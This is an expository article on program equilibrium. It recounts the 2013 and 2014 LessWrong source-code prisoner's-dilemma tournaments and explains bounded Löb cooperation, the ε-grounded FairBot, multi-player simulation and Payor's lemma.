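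selbram's own entry was a version of MimicBot, the design that contestants discussed most before the deadline. Like Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, MimicBot usually copies the result of a simulation but occasionally cooperates at once, which stops two copies from simulating each other forever. selbram added a test of whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. A program has to do this if it wants to find out how its opponent would treat it, whereas CooperateBots and random players have no need to. The test was meant to pick out opponents that took no real account of the other program, so that selbram's entry could defect against them.

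selbram had expected many more MimicBots and much more mutual cooperation. In the official run the entry never cooperated at all, so in practice it was a DefectBot. Nobody had submitted an actual DefectBot, and a reader checked whether this one was a fair substitute. Of the entries that cooperated with it, all but two would always have cooperated with a DefectBot too. One of these looked for certain words in its opponent's code. It cooperated with selbram's entry because the code contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with a DefectBot because the code contained none of "quine", "eval" and "thread". So a DefectBot would probably have come close to the top of the rerun.

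Quinn's program did even better. It defected against everything except the three CooperateBots, which gave it 17 points, and its official score of 33 means that eight opponents cooperated with it. In the rerun, an average of about ten opponents did.

The nine-second wait in Quinn's entry did not produce those points. It made any program that ran the entry twice exceed the ten-second limit. Quinn assumed that such a program would otherwise discover the defection and defect in return, so a time-out would leave Quinn's score unchanged and lower the rival's by a point. This assumption may have been wrong for HonoreDB's entry, which timed out against Quinn's but cooperated with selbram's, which also defected. Without the wait, Quinn might have got 3 points against HonoreDB instead of 1.

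Quinn's treatment of CooperateBots seems to have been more useful. Exploiting them would have earned 3 more points, but Quinn hoped that cooperating with them would fool programs that test how an opponent treats a CooperateBot, as MamaBear, the sample program in the contest rules, did. Quinn's entry got cooperation from about two more opponents on average than selbram's, which was worth 4 points. After subtracting the 3 points it gave up, the net gain was about 1 point, almost exactly its lead. Contestants who wrote such tests could bluff too. One announced an entry that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, but another user later reported that the submitted entry defected against exactly those programs.

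One contestant who submitted a CooperateBot had noticed in the comments that people were more interested in mutual cooperation than in exploiting others, and thought a CooperateBot might do well while cleverer programs failed to cooperate with each other. Another had simulated the contest in Python using the strategies people were discussing, and CooperateBot had ranked fairly high. This contestant also wanted a baseline for the other entries and didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more complicated.

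In the rerun, about 13 of a CooperateBot's 20 opponents cooperated with it, compared with about eight for selbram's entry. The five extra cooperators earned the CooperateBot 10 points, but it gave up the 20 points that selbram's entry gained by defecting every time. Too few programs rewarded cooperation for the CooperateBot to break even, which would have required ten more cooperators than selbram's entry had.

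### What the contest says about proof-based agents

Before the deadline, someone asked whether an agent that searched for proofs could finish within ten seconds. The reply was discouraging, because such a program would have to contain a theorem prover and prove things about itself and its opponent's prover. The person who replied suggested that LaVictoire hold a separate tournament, since Bárász and Herreshoff already had a program that could handle modal agents.

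None of the contestants' or readers' accounts of the entries mentions a search for proofs. The four longest programs, including selbram's, used threads to run their opponents and stop them if they took too long.

nshepperd's entry came closest to a modal agent. It began as a variation on PrudentBot with two tests, one of whether the opponent would cooperate if the program did, and one of whether the opponent would defect against DefectBot. It ran simulations where PrudentBot searches for proofs. nshepperd removed the second test, fearing that programs like MamaBear would punish an entry that exploited CooperateBots, and regretted this when three CooperateBots turned up. A bug did more obvious damage. The entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's standard command for running code, which is how most simulators worked. It averaged 26.55, slightly more than the CooperateBots.

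The low scores of the more elaborate entries are therefore weak evidence against the agents that Barasz and colleagues describe. The contest does show that a program that must read unfamiliar code within ten seconds faces difficulties the theory leaves out, and that nobody had a proof-based program ready to overcome them.

Random opponents are a smaller problem for proof-based agents than for simulators. There is no proof that a coin-tosser will cooperate, so an agent that follows FairBot's rule defects. It averages 2 points, half a point more than a program that copies a single simulated toss. A program can also recognise such opponents without a theorem prover. Before the deadline, someone suggested defecting against any program that never uses its opponent's code.

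It is less clear how well PrudentBot would have done. It would have defected against the entries that chose at random and exploited the three CooperateBots, but it would have lost the cooperation of any entry that required opponents to cooperate with CooperateBots. Such entries seem to have affected the result, since they probably account for Quinn's lead.

The contestants who worked hardest had mostly prepared for each other. Nate Soares, who took part in MIRI's December workshop that year, entered the contest and had also published a long analysis of it. One reader thought the analysis was completely wrong about the likely opponents, and said this was because people who put a lot of work into an entry assume that others will too. Soares's program averaged 32.93 and came fifth in the rerun. BloodyShrimp's entry measured whether its opponent changed size when it reproduced itself. This trick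 was aimed at other simulators, but it worked mainly on simple programs that ran tests like the one in the sample entry.

The choice of Scheme kept some people from entering and led others to submit simple programs. One contestant noticed that their simple program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it. Mennen was disappointed with the results and doubted that a second contest would go better unless the rules made effective programs easier to write. Readers suggested repeating each match, adding some standard opponents and restricting the language. Some also wanted successful programs to multiply over several generations, which would soon have removed the CooperateBots and put the random players at a greater disadvantage.

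### The sequel in 2014

In August 2014 another LessWrong user, tetronian2, announced a second tournament with different rules. Entrants wrote in Haskell, and their programs could run each other but not read each other's source code. The game was also iterated, with each pair playing 100 rounds and able to respond to earlier moves. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5 while the cooperator got 0. The lowest scorers dropped out after each stage until there was a winner or a tie.

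Eleven bots took part, two of them by the same author because of a mix-up. This time the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place overall, each winning or sharing the win in 968 runs. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third with 963.

All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated only if it would. They almost always cooperated with each other, and the organiser credited their success to the points this guaranteed them. DefectBot, whose nearest equivalent did well in 2013, never got past the first stage, because its opponents could see it defect and defect in return for the rest of the match.

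Retaliation probably mattered more than simulation. SimHatingTitForTat, which ran no simulations, survived the first stage in every run, and its author noted that only CheeseBot had a higher average score in that stage. It cooperated first, then copied its opponent's previous move, and it defected against any opponent that had ever departed from this rule. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit-for-tat, which just copies the previous move, would have done about as well as his own entry.

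Simulation was most useful near the end of a match. A program that only copies past moves cannot punish a defection in round 100, the last round. One that simulates round 100 beforehand can predict the defection and retaliate before it happens. If each simulation looks only at later rounds, the fixed length of the match also ensures that the simulations eventually stop.

Awarding the prize by rank distorted play here too. TatForTit won 32 runs outright, and in each of them it defected against CheeseBot in round 98, after which both defected in the last two rounds. Full cooperation would have given them 300 points each. Instead, TatForTit got 298 and CheeseBot 293, so TatForTit gave up 2 points to lower its rival's score by 7, and CheeseBot was eliminated.

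## Cooperation when proof search is limited

FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs with no limit on length. LaVictoire and colleagues argued that versions with a length limit would behave the same way, but they did not prove it. According to MIRI, some readers objected to the infinite methods and worried that some of the results would fail for finite computations. Critch, in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, recalls that several people he knew expected limited agents to cooperate too, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He was a little suspicious, since a proof is sometimes hard to write up because the claim is false.

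Critch (2016) supplied the proof. Earlier work by Pavel Pudlák on the lengths of proofs did not quite apply, because the agents' definitions often refer to the lengths of proofs about the agents themselves.

### FairBot with a limit

FairBot_k is FairBot with a limit of k characters on the proofs it considers.

```
FairBot_k(X):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows "X(FairBot_k) = C":
        return C
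    else:
        return D
```

Oesterheld suggests a million characters as an example of k. Only finitely many strings are that long or shorter, so the program can check them all and stop. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable if its proof system is sound.

Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate when k is large enough. This is surprising if one assumes that proving the other copy cooperates requires tracing what it does. Each copy checks a vast number of strings, so a record of its run would be far longer than k characters, and raising k lengthens that run too. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell report asking around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do. After about five minutes' discussion in small groups, around 95% expected the search to run out and the program to defect.

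A proof can establish what a search will find without tracing the search. Anyone who knows that a box contains a key knows that a thorough search of the box will find it. FairBot_k's code guarantees that it cooperates if cooperation has a proof of at most k characters. This guarantee resembles the premise of Löb's theorem, but the ordinary theorem is not enough, because it requires any proof of cooperation to lead to cooperation, and FairBot_k ignores proofs longer than k characters.

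### Löb's theorem with limits

Let S be the agents' proof system, and write □[n]φ for "φ has a proof in S of at most n characters". S must be able to describe any computable function, write a number k in roughly log k characters, and use abbreviations within proofs. It must also be able to verify its own proofs in a limited number of characters. In the simplest case, there is a constant e such that for any proof of n characters, S can prove in at most e × n characters that the proof is valid.

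For that case, Critch, Dennis and Russell state the *parametric bounded Löb theorem* as follows. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than log k. Suppose that for some number k₁, S proves

for all k > k₁, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number k₂ such that S proves

for all k > k₂, p(k).

To apply this to FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. S can prove the premise from the code, so for every k above some threshold, both copies cooperate.

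As printed, the growth condition requires only that f(k) eventually exceed *some* positive multiple of log k. If that multiple is tiny, the limit is too short to fit even the sentence p(k), because writing k takes about log k characters. S could then verify the premise for a false p(k), because no proof of p(k) would fit within the limit. The condition should therefore require f(k) to eventually exceed *every* multiple of log k, as f(k) = k does.

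### Where the lengths enter the proof

The proof follows the ordinary one, except that the self-referential sentence includes a smaller limit, g(k), equal to f(k) divided by a constant larger than e + 1. The diagonal lemma provides a formula ψ(k) that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". In the table, "overhead" means some fixed multiple of log k, the length added by writing k into a proof.

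| Step | What S proves for all large k | Length involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k)) | One proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k costs only overhead. |
| 2 | If ψ(k) has a proof within g(k), then □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k) has a proof too. | g(k) + overhead |
| 3 | If ψ(k) has a proof within g(k), then □[g(k)]ψ(k) has a proof too. | e × g(k) + overhead |
| 4 | □[g(k)]ψ(k) → □[f(k)]p(k), by combining steps 2 and 3 | (e + 1) × g(k) + overhead **must fit within f(k)** |
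| 5 | □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k), by the premise of the theorem | No new limit |
| 6 | ψ(k), by steps 1 and 5 | One proof of fixed length N covers every large k. |
| 7 | □[g(k)]ψ(k) | N + overhead **must fit within g(k)** |
| 8 | p(k), by steps 5 and 7 | No new limit |

Step 7 is why the argument needs the parameter k. If ψ contained a single fixed limit, its proof might be longer than that limit, and raising the limit would change both ψ and its proof. With k as a variable, one proof of length N covers every large k. Since N stays the same while g(k) keeps growing, the proof fits within g(k) once k is large enough.

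Suppose, using invented figures, that f(k) = k, e = 10, g(k) = k/20, N is a million characters and the overhead is 1,000 × log₂ k. Step 4 then works once k reaches about 33,400, but step 7 works only once k reaches about 20.5 million. With these figures, the threshold depends mainly on the length of the general argument.

Critch also allows the work needed to check a proof to be any increasing computable function of the proof's length, which he calls the *proof expansion function*. If checking takes more work, f has to grow faster. The argument still needs a function g that outgrows every multiple of log k but is small enough that the work of checking a proof of g(k) characters fits within f(k).

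### How large is the threshold?

Critch proves that a threshold exists but gives no number. Two copies of FairBot_10 defect because no proof of cooperation fits into ten characters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* asks readers about a similar match with k = 10¹², but the theorem that follows covers only "large" k, so strictly speaking it leaves that case open. The paper does estimate that a much easier proof, showing that DefectBot defects, should take less than a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, in any reasonable proof language.

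In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) worried that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. PA's axioms also hold in unintended structures, called non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If the threshold were one of these, no limit a programmer could choose would reach it.

Stevens's objection fails because the theorem, rather than S, asserts that the threshold exists. According to the theorem, there is an ordinary number k₂ for which S proves "for all k > k₂, p(k)". The proof finds k₂ by comparing the lengths of ordinary finite proofs, and a program's search likewise goes through ordinary finite strings. However, k₂ could still be too large to be useful.

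### Agents with different code and different limits

When two FairBots have different limits, one may be unable to state the claim it needs to prove, because FairBot_m's code contains the number m. If m has ten million digits, for example, a program that can search only proofs of up to a million characters cannot write down the claim that FairBot_m cooperates. Critch solves this by adding to each agent's limit an allowance G that grows with the length of its opponent's code.

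Write |X| for the length of X's code. An agent A_k with limit k is *G-fair* if S proves that, for every opponent X,

□[k + G(|X|)](X(A_k) = C) → A_k(X) = C.

A G-fair agent A_k must cooperate whenever a sufficiently short proof shows that its opponent cooperates with it. Critch's second theorem states that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above some threshold. The limits m and n need not be close, and the programs may be in different languages.

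Like the proof for two FairBots with different code, the criterion uses only the half of FairBot's rule about when to cooperate, so CooperateBot meets it too. To be unexploitable as well, an agent must defect when it finds no proof, as FairBot_k does. CliqueBot fails the criterion because it defects against cooperators with different code. Any version of PrudentBot that exploits CooperateBot also fails, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to PrudentBot.

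The result appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* three years later, and its presentation reflects the change of audience. The 2016 abstract refers to "powerful implications" for game theory and contrasts the method with earlier equilibria that relied on identical programs. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019) instead presents two theorems and names theorem provers and formal verification software as systems that the first one covers. The later statement of the theorem is also slightly more general. The 2016 version that Stevens quotes has a premise about every k, whereas the lemma in the 2022 paper needs the premise only for k above k₁. This matters for agents that satisfy the premise only when k is large enough.

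### Programs that cooperate unless they can prove defection

Critch, Dennis and Russell use the theorem to compare two opposite policies. The first, DUPOC(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), is the same as FairBot_k. The second is CUPOD(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

```
CUPOD_k(X):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows "X(CUPOD_k) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
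```

CUPOD seems the nicer of the two. If its proof system is sound, it defects only against opponents that defect, so it never exploits anyone. But it can be exploited. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

When two copies of CUPOD meet, one might expect neither to find a reason to defect. But let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". The code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true:

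□[k]p(k) → p(k).

The bounded theorem implies that p(k) holds for every large k. Each copy finds a proof that the other defects, and so defects itself. The two copies therefore get 1 each, even though they cooperate by default. Two DUPOCs, which defect by default, get 2 each.

The result extends to agents that cooperate only with some probability. A randomized version of DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When q is at least one half and k is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81.

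### Programs that reason about "if I cooperate"

CIMCIC is one of two more programs that look for proofs of conditional statements. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other when k is large, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof of mutual cooperation that takes up half the limit leaves room for the few extra lines needed to derive the conditional, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k/2. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other for the same reason.

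To pre-empt exploitation, DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell prove that it defects against its copy and against CUPOD, but in an exercise they give mutual cooperation as the result of its match with CooperateBot. For large k, their own bounded theorem implies that DIMCID defects in that match too. A proof that DIMCID defects would make the "if" part false, and so would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", whoever the opponent is. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by the bounded theorem it does defect. Critch had reported similar behaviour in 2016 for IndignationBot, which he found defects against CooperateBot "and everyone else".

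The table compares these results with those for unlimited proof search, which follow from the chain of worlds in a few lines. Each pair lists the first-named agent's move first.

| Match | Unlimited search | Limit k, for large k |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | C, C | C, C (proved) |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | D, D | D, D (proved) |
| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | C, C | C, C (proved) |
| DUPOC and CIMCIC | C, C | C, C (proved) |
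| CUPOD and DIMCID | D, D | D, D (proved) |
| DUPOC and DIMCID | D, D | D, D (listed as open, but follows from the argument above) |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | D, C | D, C (conjectured) |
| CUPOD and CIMCIC | C, D | Open |

The last two matches are hard because both searches fail. With unlimited search, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects at world 0. From world 1 on, neither has the proof it searches for, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Löb's theorem shows that certain proofs exist, but it is little help in showing that a search will fail. A limited search always ends, so PA can in principle prove that it fails by checking every string, but such a proof is far too long for either agent to find. Nobody has shown whether a shorter one exists.

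### PrudentBot and other open problems

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* includes among its ten open problems whether a limited version of PrudentBot exists. The unlimited version needs PA+1 for its DefectBot test because PA cannot rule out false proofs. With limited search, PA can rule out a short false proof by checking every candidate, so the choice between two systems becomes a question of how long such proofs are and how much longer the second search should be. Oesterheld agrees that these details matter more for PrudentBot than for DUPOC.

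The general task is to find a version of GL that tracks proof lengths. Bárász and Herreshoff's program could then report how large a limit each agent needs, as well as what the agent does. Until someone finds such a version, the claim that every modal agent has a counterpart with limited proof search remains unproved.

Another problem adds a third move, *encroach*, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. An agent that encroaches on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 2. If both encroach, each gets 0. A natural agent would look for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach if it found neither. The difficulty is again that the second search matters only if the first has failed, and the theorem does not show how to prove that it has failed.

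Critch, Dennis and Russell also ask when a population that includes DUPOCs will end up containing only agents that reward provable cooperation. DUPOCs encourage this because they cooperate with such agents and defect against programs whose code is too convoluted to analyse, even if those programs would have cooperated.

### Institutions as programs

Companies and governments can also open their rules to inspection, and Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that some of them could cooperate as DUPOCs do. Suppose two institutions each have policies, staff and a culture that lead them to cooperate once they know the other will. Each inspects the other and records what it finds. They then sign what the paper calls a "cooperative affidavit", in which they predict that both will cooperate and explain why the prediction is self-fulfilling. The affidavit only gives each institution the knowledge that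 the other will cooperate, which its own policies require before it does the same. It is not a contract and provides no means of enforcement.

The reverse can happen to institutions that resemble CUPOD. If they cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection, greater openness could make both defect. The paper therefore advises institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to move towards DUPOC's policy before they do so.

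This is sensible advice for any institution whose trust rests on ignorance, but the theorem supports it only by analogy. The affidavit's argument refers directly to itself, whereas the theorem's proof uses the artificial sentence ψ. The paper's first open problem is whether Löb's theorem has a proof that refers to itself in the same direct way. The theorem also assumes reasoners that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the resources needed to produce them. Inspectors might establish that a company usually follows its policies, but not with the certainty of a proof about source code.

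The paper connects the idea to research on self-fulfilling prophecies, including currency crises that happen because investors expect them. It also cites Paul Krugman's warning that it is generally very hard to tell such crises from ones that would have happened anyway.

The last argument Critch, Dennis and Russell make concerns ordinary game theory. For two people to play a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game, each must somehow learn what the other will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell ask why people who can become that transparent to each other wouldn't reveal conditional commitments and get a better result than mutual defection. However, knowing what someone will do takes less information than knowing how they would respond to every alternative, so enough transparency for a Nash equilibrium is not always enough for conditional commitments.

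### The cost of searching

FairBot_k's search is finite but can be too long to finish in practice. The sample code in the 2022 paper tries strings in alphabetical order, using 100 different characters, so each extra character multiplies the number of candidates by 100. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished the strings of 18 characters, and the proofs these agents need are much longer.

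The paper replies that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish "in a tiny fraction of a second". Checking a proof takes far less time than finding one, and the programmers don't need to trust whoever supplies the proof, because the program rejects incorrect ones.

Even when the proof is supplied, the code must still contain the full search, even if two cooperating programs never reach it. The argument for cooperation relies on code that cooperates if *any* proof within the limit exists, so the theorem would not apply to a program that checked one stored proof and then gave up. Against DefectBot, there is no proof of cooperation to supply, so FairBot_k has to go through every string before it defects.

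A stored proof also has to apply to the opponent. The general part of the argument is the same for all G-fair agents, so a program could store that part and search only for a proof that its opponent is G-fair. That search would be easy if both programmers followed a common standard and harder if they had never heard of each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell acknowledge this trade-off between speed and the freedom to write programs in different ways.

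For less predictable opponents, they propose guiding the search with methods from existing proof software, and they expect their results to carry over. That expectation is not a theorem, because a guided search can miss a proof that exists. As a test, they propose getting two DUPOCs to cooperate on an ordinary home computer, which they conjecture is possible, and finding out how different the two programs can be while still cooperating.

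Contestants with little computing time have used much cruder methods. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan describes a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a particular string. Filan doubts that the strategy makes sense, but thinks simple checks of the text can be better than nothing. Such a check takes almost no time, but a program can include the string and still defect.

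## Cooperation by simulation and by Payor's lemma

Searching for proofs takes a lot of computation. Simulating the opponent is simpler, but two programs that simulate each other can loop forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, showed that a little randomness prevents this. The resulting program, the ε-grounded FairBot, doesn't need a theorem prover. A later method still uses proofs but replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor that is much easier to prove.

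### A simulation that stops

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. The first copy cooperates at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs the second, which either cooperates at once or runs the first again, and so on. The chance that more than n programs run is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε, or ten programs, counting the first.

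However long the chain is, the last program in it returns C, the one before copies that C, and so on back to the start. Two copies therefore always cooperate. Two versions with different values of ε also cooperate, even if one value is zero, because the chain ends as soon as either program cooperates outright.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Playing C outright is like tit-for-tat's cooperation in the first round, and each level of simulation is like another round. The same construction works for other two-player games. It turns a strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for a single round. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and responds as the strategy would.

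### How large ε can be

Any program that always defects gets an average payoff of 1 + 2ε against the ε-grounded FairBot, as PrudentBot does, so defecting brings no advantage as long as ε is at most 1/2.

A deviator could also cooperate some of the time, with probability q. The simulated deviator receives the same input as the real one, so it cooperates with probability q in the simulation too, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. A player in this game gets 2 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 for defecting, so the deviator averages

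2(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff increases with q and reaches 2 when the deviator always cooperates. No deviation therefore earns more than 2, and two copies form a program equilibrium. In a later note, Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 on ε, because the payoffs in that note make mutual cooperation more valuable.

The program can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it averages 1 − ε in that match, where FairBot gets 1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the simulation. With ε = 0.01, the program loses an average of 0.01 per match against DefectBot, but two copies of it run a chain of 100 programs on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes these potentially long run times as a weakness.

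Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, nevertheless consider simulation more practical than proof. If the opponent contains a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its move, but another program can still run it. *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 post, argues instead that proofs are much more efficient because arguments about arguments don't cause endless recursion. That is convincing when a short proof is available, but it doesn't help against an opponent that nobody can analyse.

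### Simulators and provers cooperate with each other

In 2022 Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded FairBot and the original FairBot cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If PA proves A, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move.
3. PA can verify both steps, so it proves □A → A.
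4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Since PA has no random choices, the proof treats the program's coin tosses as an infinite string of input bits. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program cooperates outright when the first n bits are all 0. The argument in PA then needs only two cases, strings that begin with n zeros and strings that don't.

CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because that statement follows directly from the code of the ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot needs the repair described earlier, with its threshold θ no higher than 1 − ε. Under that condition, and with 0 < ε ≤ 1/2, any two of these four programs form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is incompatible with all of them.

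The proof uses the idealised FairBot, which no computer can run. A real simulator would have to run a FairBot with limited proof search and wait for that search to finish, so the pair would need the computation required by both methods.

### Games with more players

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program acts outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1, that average is 1.8, and the tree of simulations ends only one time in nine.

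A program could simulate one randomly chosen player instead, but Cooper and colleagues give a game where this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 units, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or punish player 2 or 3 by moving 3 units from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't determine whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3.

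Their solution is to fix the depth of the simulation in advance. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is its position in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates all the players at each earlier position by removing numbers from the front of the list they receive, and then responds to the whole history of moves. No chain of simulations is more than T levels deep, and the list a simulated program receives doesn't show how many positions come after its own.

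In the example, player 1 can now see who defected first. A defector gains 5 units, but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and 3 more when the remaining player defects in response. The others detect the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so defecting brings no expected net gain if 5 ≤ 6(1 − ε), which holds when ε is at most 1/6.

These programs stop with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite because the number of simulations multiplies at each level. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so if a program stores each result and reuses it, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

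The outcomes the programs can sustain depend on whether they all receive the same random list. Cooper and colleagues prove that, if they do, the programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the other players could limit that player to. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's result for programs that compare text, and it doesn't require identical code.

Separate lists lose some of these outcomes. Suppose three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do, everyone gets 9.

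Pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. Each of the other pirates then sees Pirate 1 defect in every simulation or in none. Because their lists are separate, both see defection only 9 times in 16, and a single lawyer achieves nothing. Pirate 1 averages more than 10.6 however they respond, so mutual cooperation isn't stable with separate lists, though it is with a shared one.

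Cooper and colleagues also show that, without shared randomness, even a much broader class of simulation-based programs cannot recover all of Tennenholtz's outcomes. Exactly which outcomes these programs can recover is still an open question. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's programs to games where players have private information and may need to reveal it to cooperate.

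### Payor's lemma

Cooperation between FairBots depends on Löb's theorem, whose proof uses the artificial sentence ψ. Payor's lemma gives a proof of cooperation that avoids ψ. It states that for any sentence x,

if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Payor's lemma replaces the premise of Löb's theorem, "if x is provable, then x is true", with "if PA can prove that a proof of x would make x true, then x is true". Its proof uses only the first two of Löb's three properties of provability, that PA can verify its own proofs and that it can combine them.

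| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True in ordinary logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Properties 1 and 2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Property 1, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

The lemma therefore holds in weaker logics than GL, as Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. Cooperation still involves self-reference, but the self-reference is now in x itself, which describes programs that search for proofs about x.

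### Groups that check themselves

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, applied the lemma to groups of any size. Take three agents, let A, B and C be the sentences that each of them cooperates, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". Each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of E would make E true:

□(□E → E) → A,

□(□E → E) → B,

□(□E → E) → C.

Together these give □(□E → E) → E. This is the premise of Payor's lemma with E as x, so PA proves E and everyone cooperates. The agents may use different proof systems, as long as each contains PA. □ then means that every member's system proves the statement, and properties 1 and 2 still hold.

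One commenter on the post noticed that an agent would also satisfy its condition if it proved that E has no proof, because "if E is provable, then E" is true whenever E is unprovable. Another reader thought an agent that cooperates for this reason would be self-destructive. The reply was that this never happens, because PA, if consistent, can't prove that any sentence is unprovable.

That reply works when everyone uses the same system. If an agent cooperates only when PA proves □E → E, Löb's theorem implies that PA also proves E, so everyone cooperates if PA is sound. Löb's theorem therefore still helps show that the agent is safe, even though the proof of cooperation doesn't need it.

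The reply fails if the systems differ. Suppose A searches in PA+1, while B is a DefectBot whose assigned system is PA. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA has no proof of the false sentence E. This makes □E → E trivially true, so A cooperates and B exploits it. B doesn't follow the rule, so this doesn't contradict Critch's theorem, but agents with different systems need an extra safeguard.

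### What the lemma gains

With two players, the corresponding agent cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates whenever there is a proof that the agent does. Writing A for the agent's move and B for the opponent's, the rule is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

A commenter on Critch's post proved that the rule A ↔ □(□A → B) is equivalent to A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, PA proves □A → B. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves □A, and therefore B. With unlimited search, the new agent makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

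FairBots can also cooperate in larger groups. If each one cooperates when PA proves that all the others do, then PA proves □E → E, and Löb's theorem gives E. The advantage of Payor's lemma is a shorter proof, which Critch estimates at about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem. A shorter proof matters most for programs with limited proof search, but the comments on the post contain only unfinished sketches of a bounded version.

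A larger potential gain is cooperation between uncertain agents. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 post, argues that Löb-based cooperation is too fragile because it can depend on whether an agent uses PA or PA+1, even if the agent is almost sure that both are sound. Replacing "provable" with "very probable" would help, but Löb's theorem no longer holds after that change.

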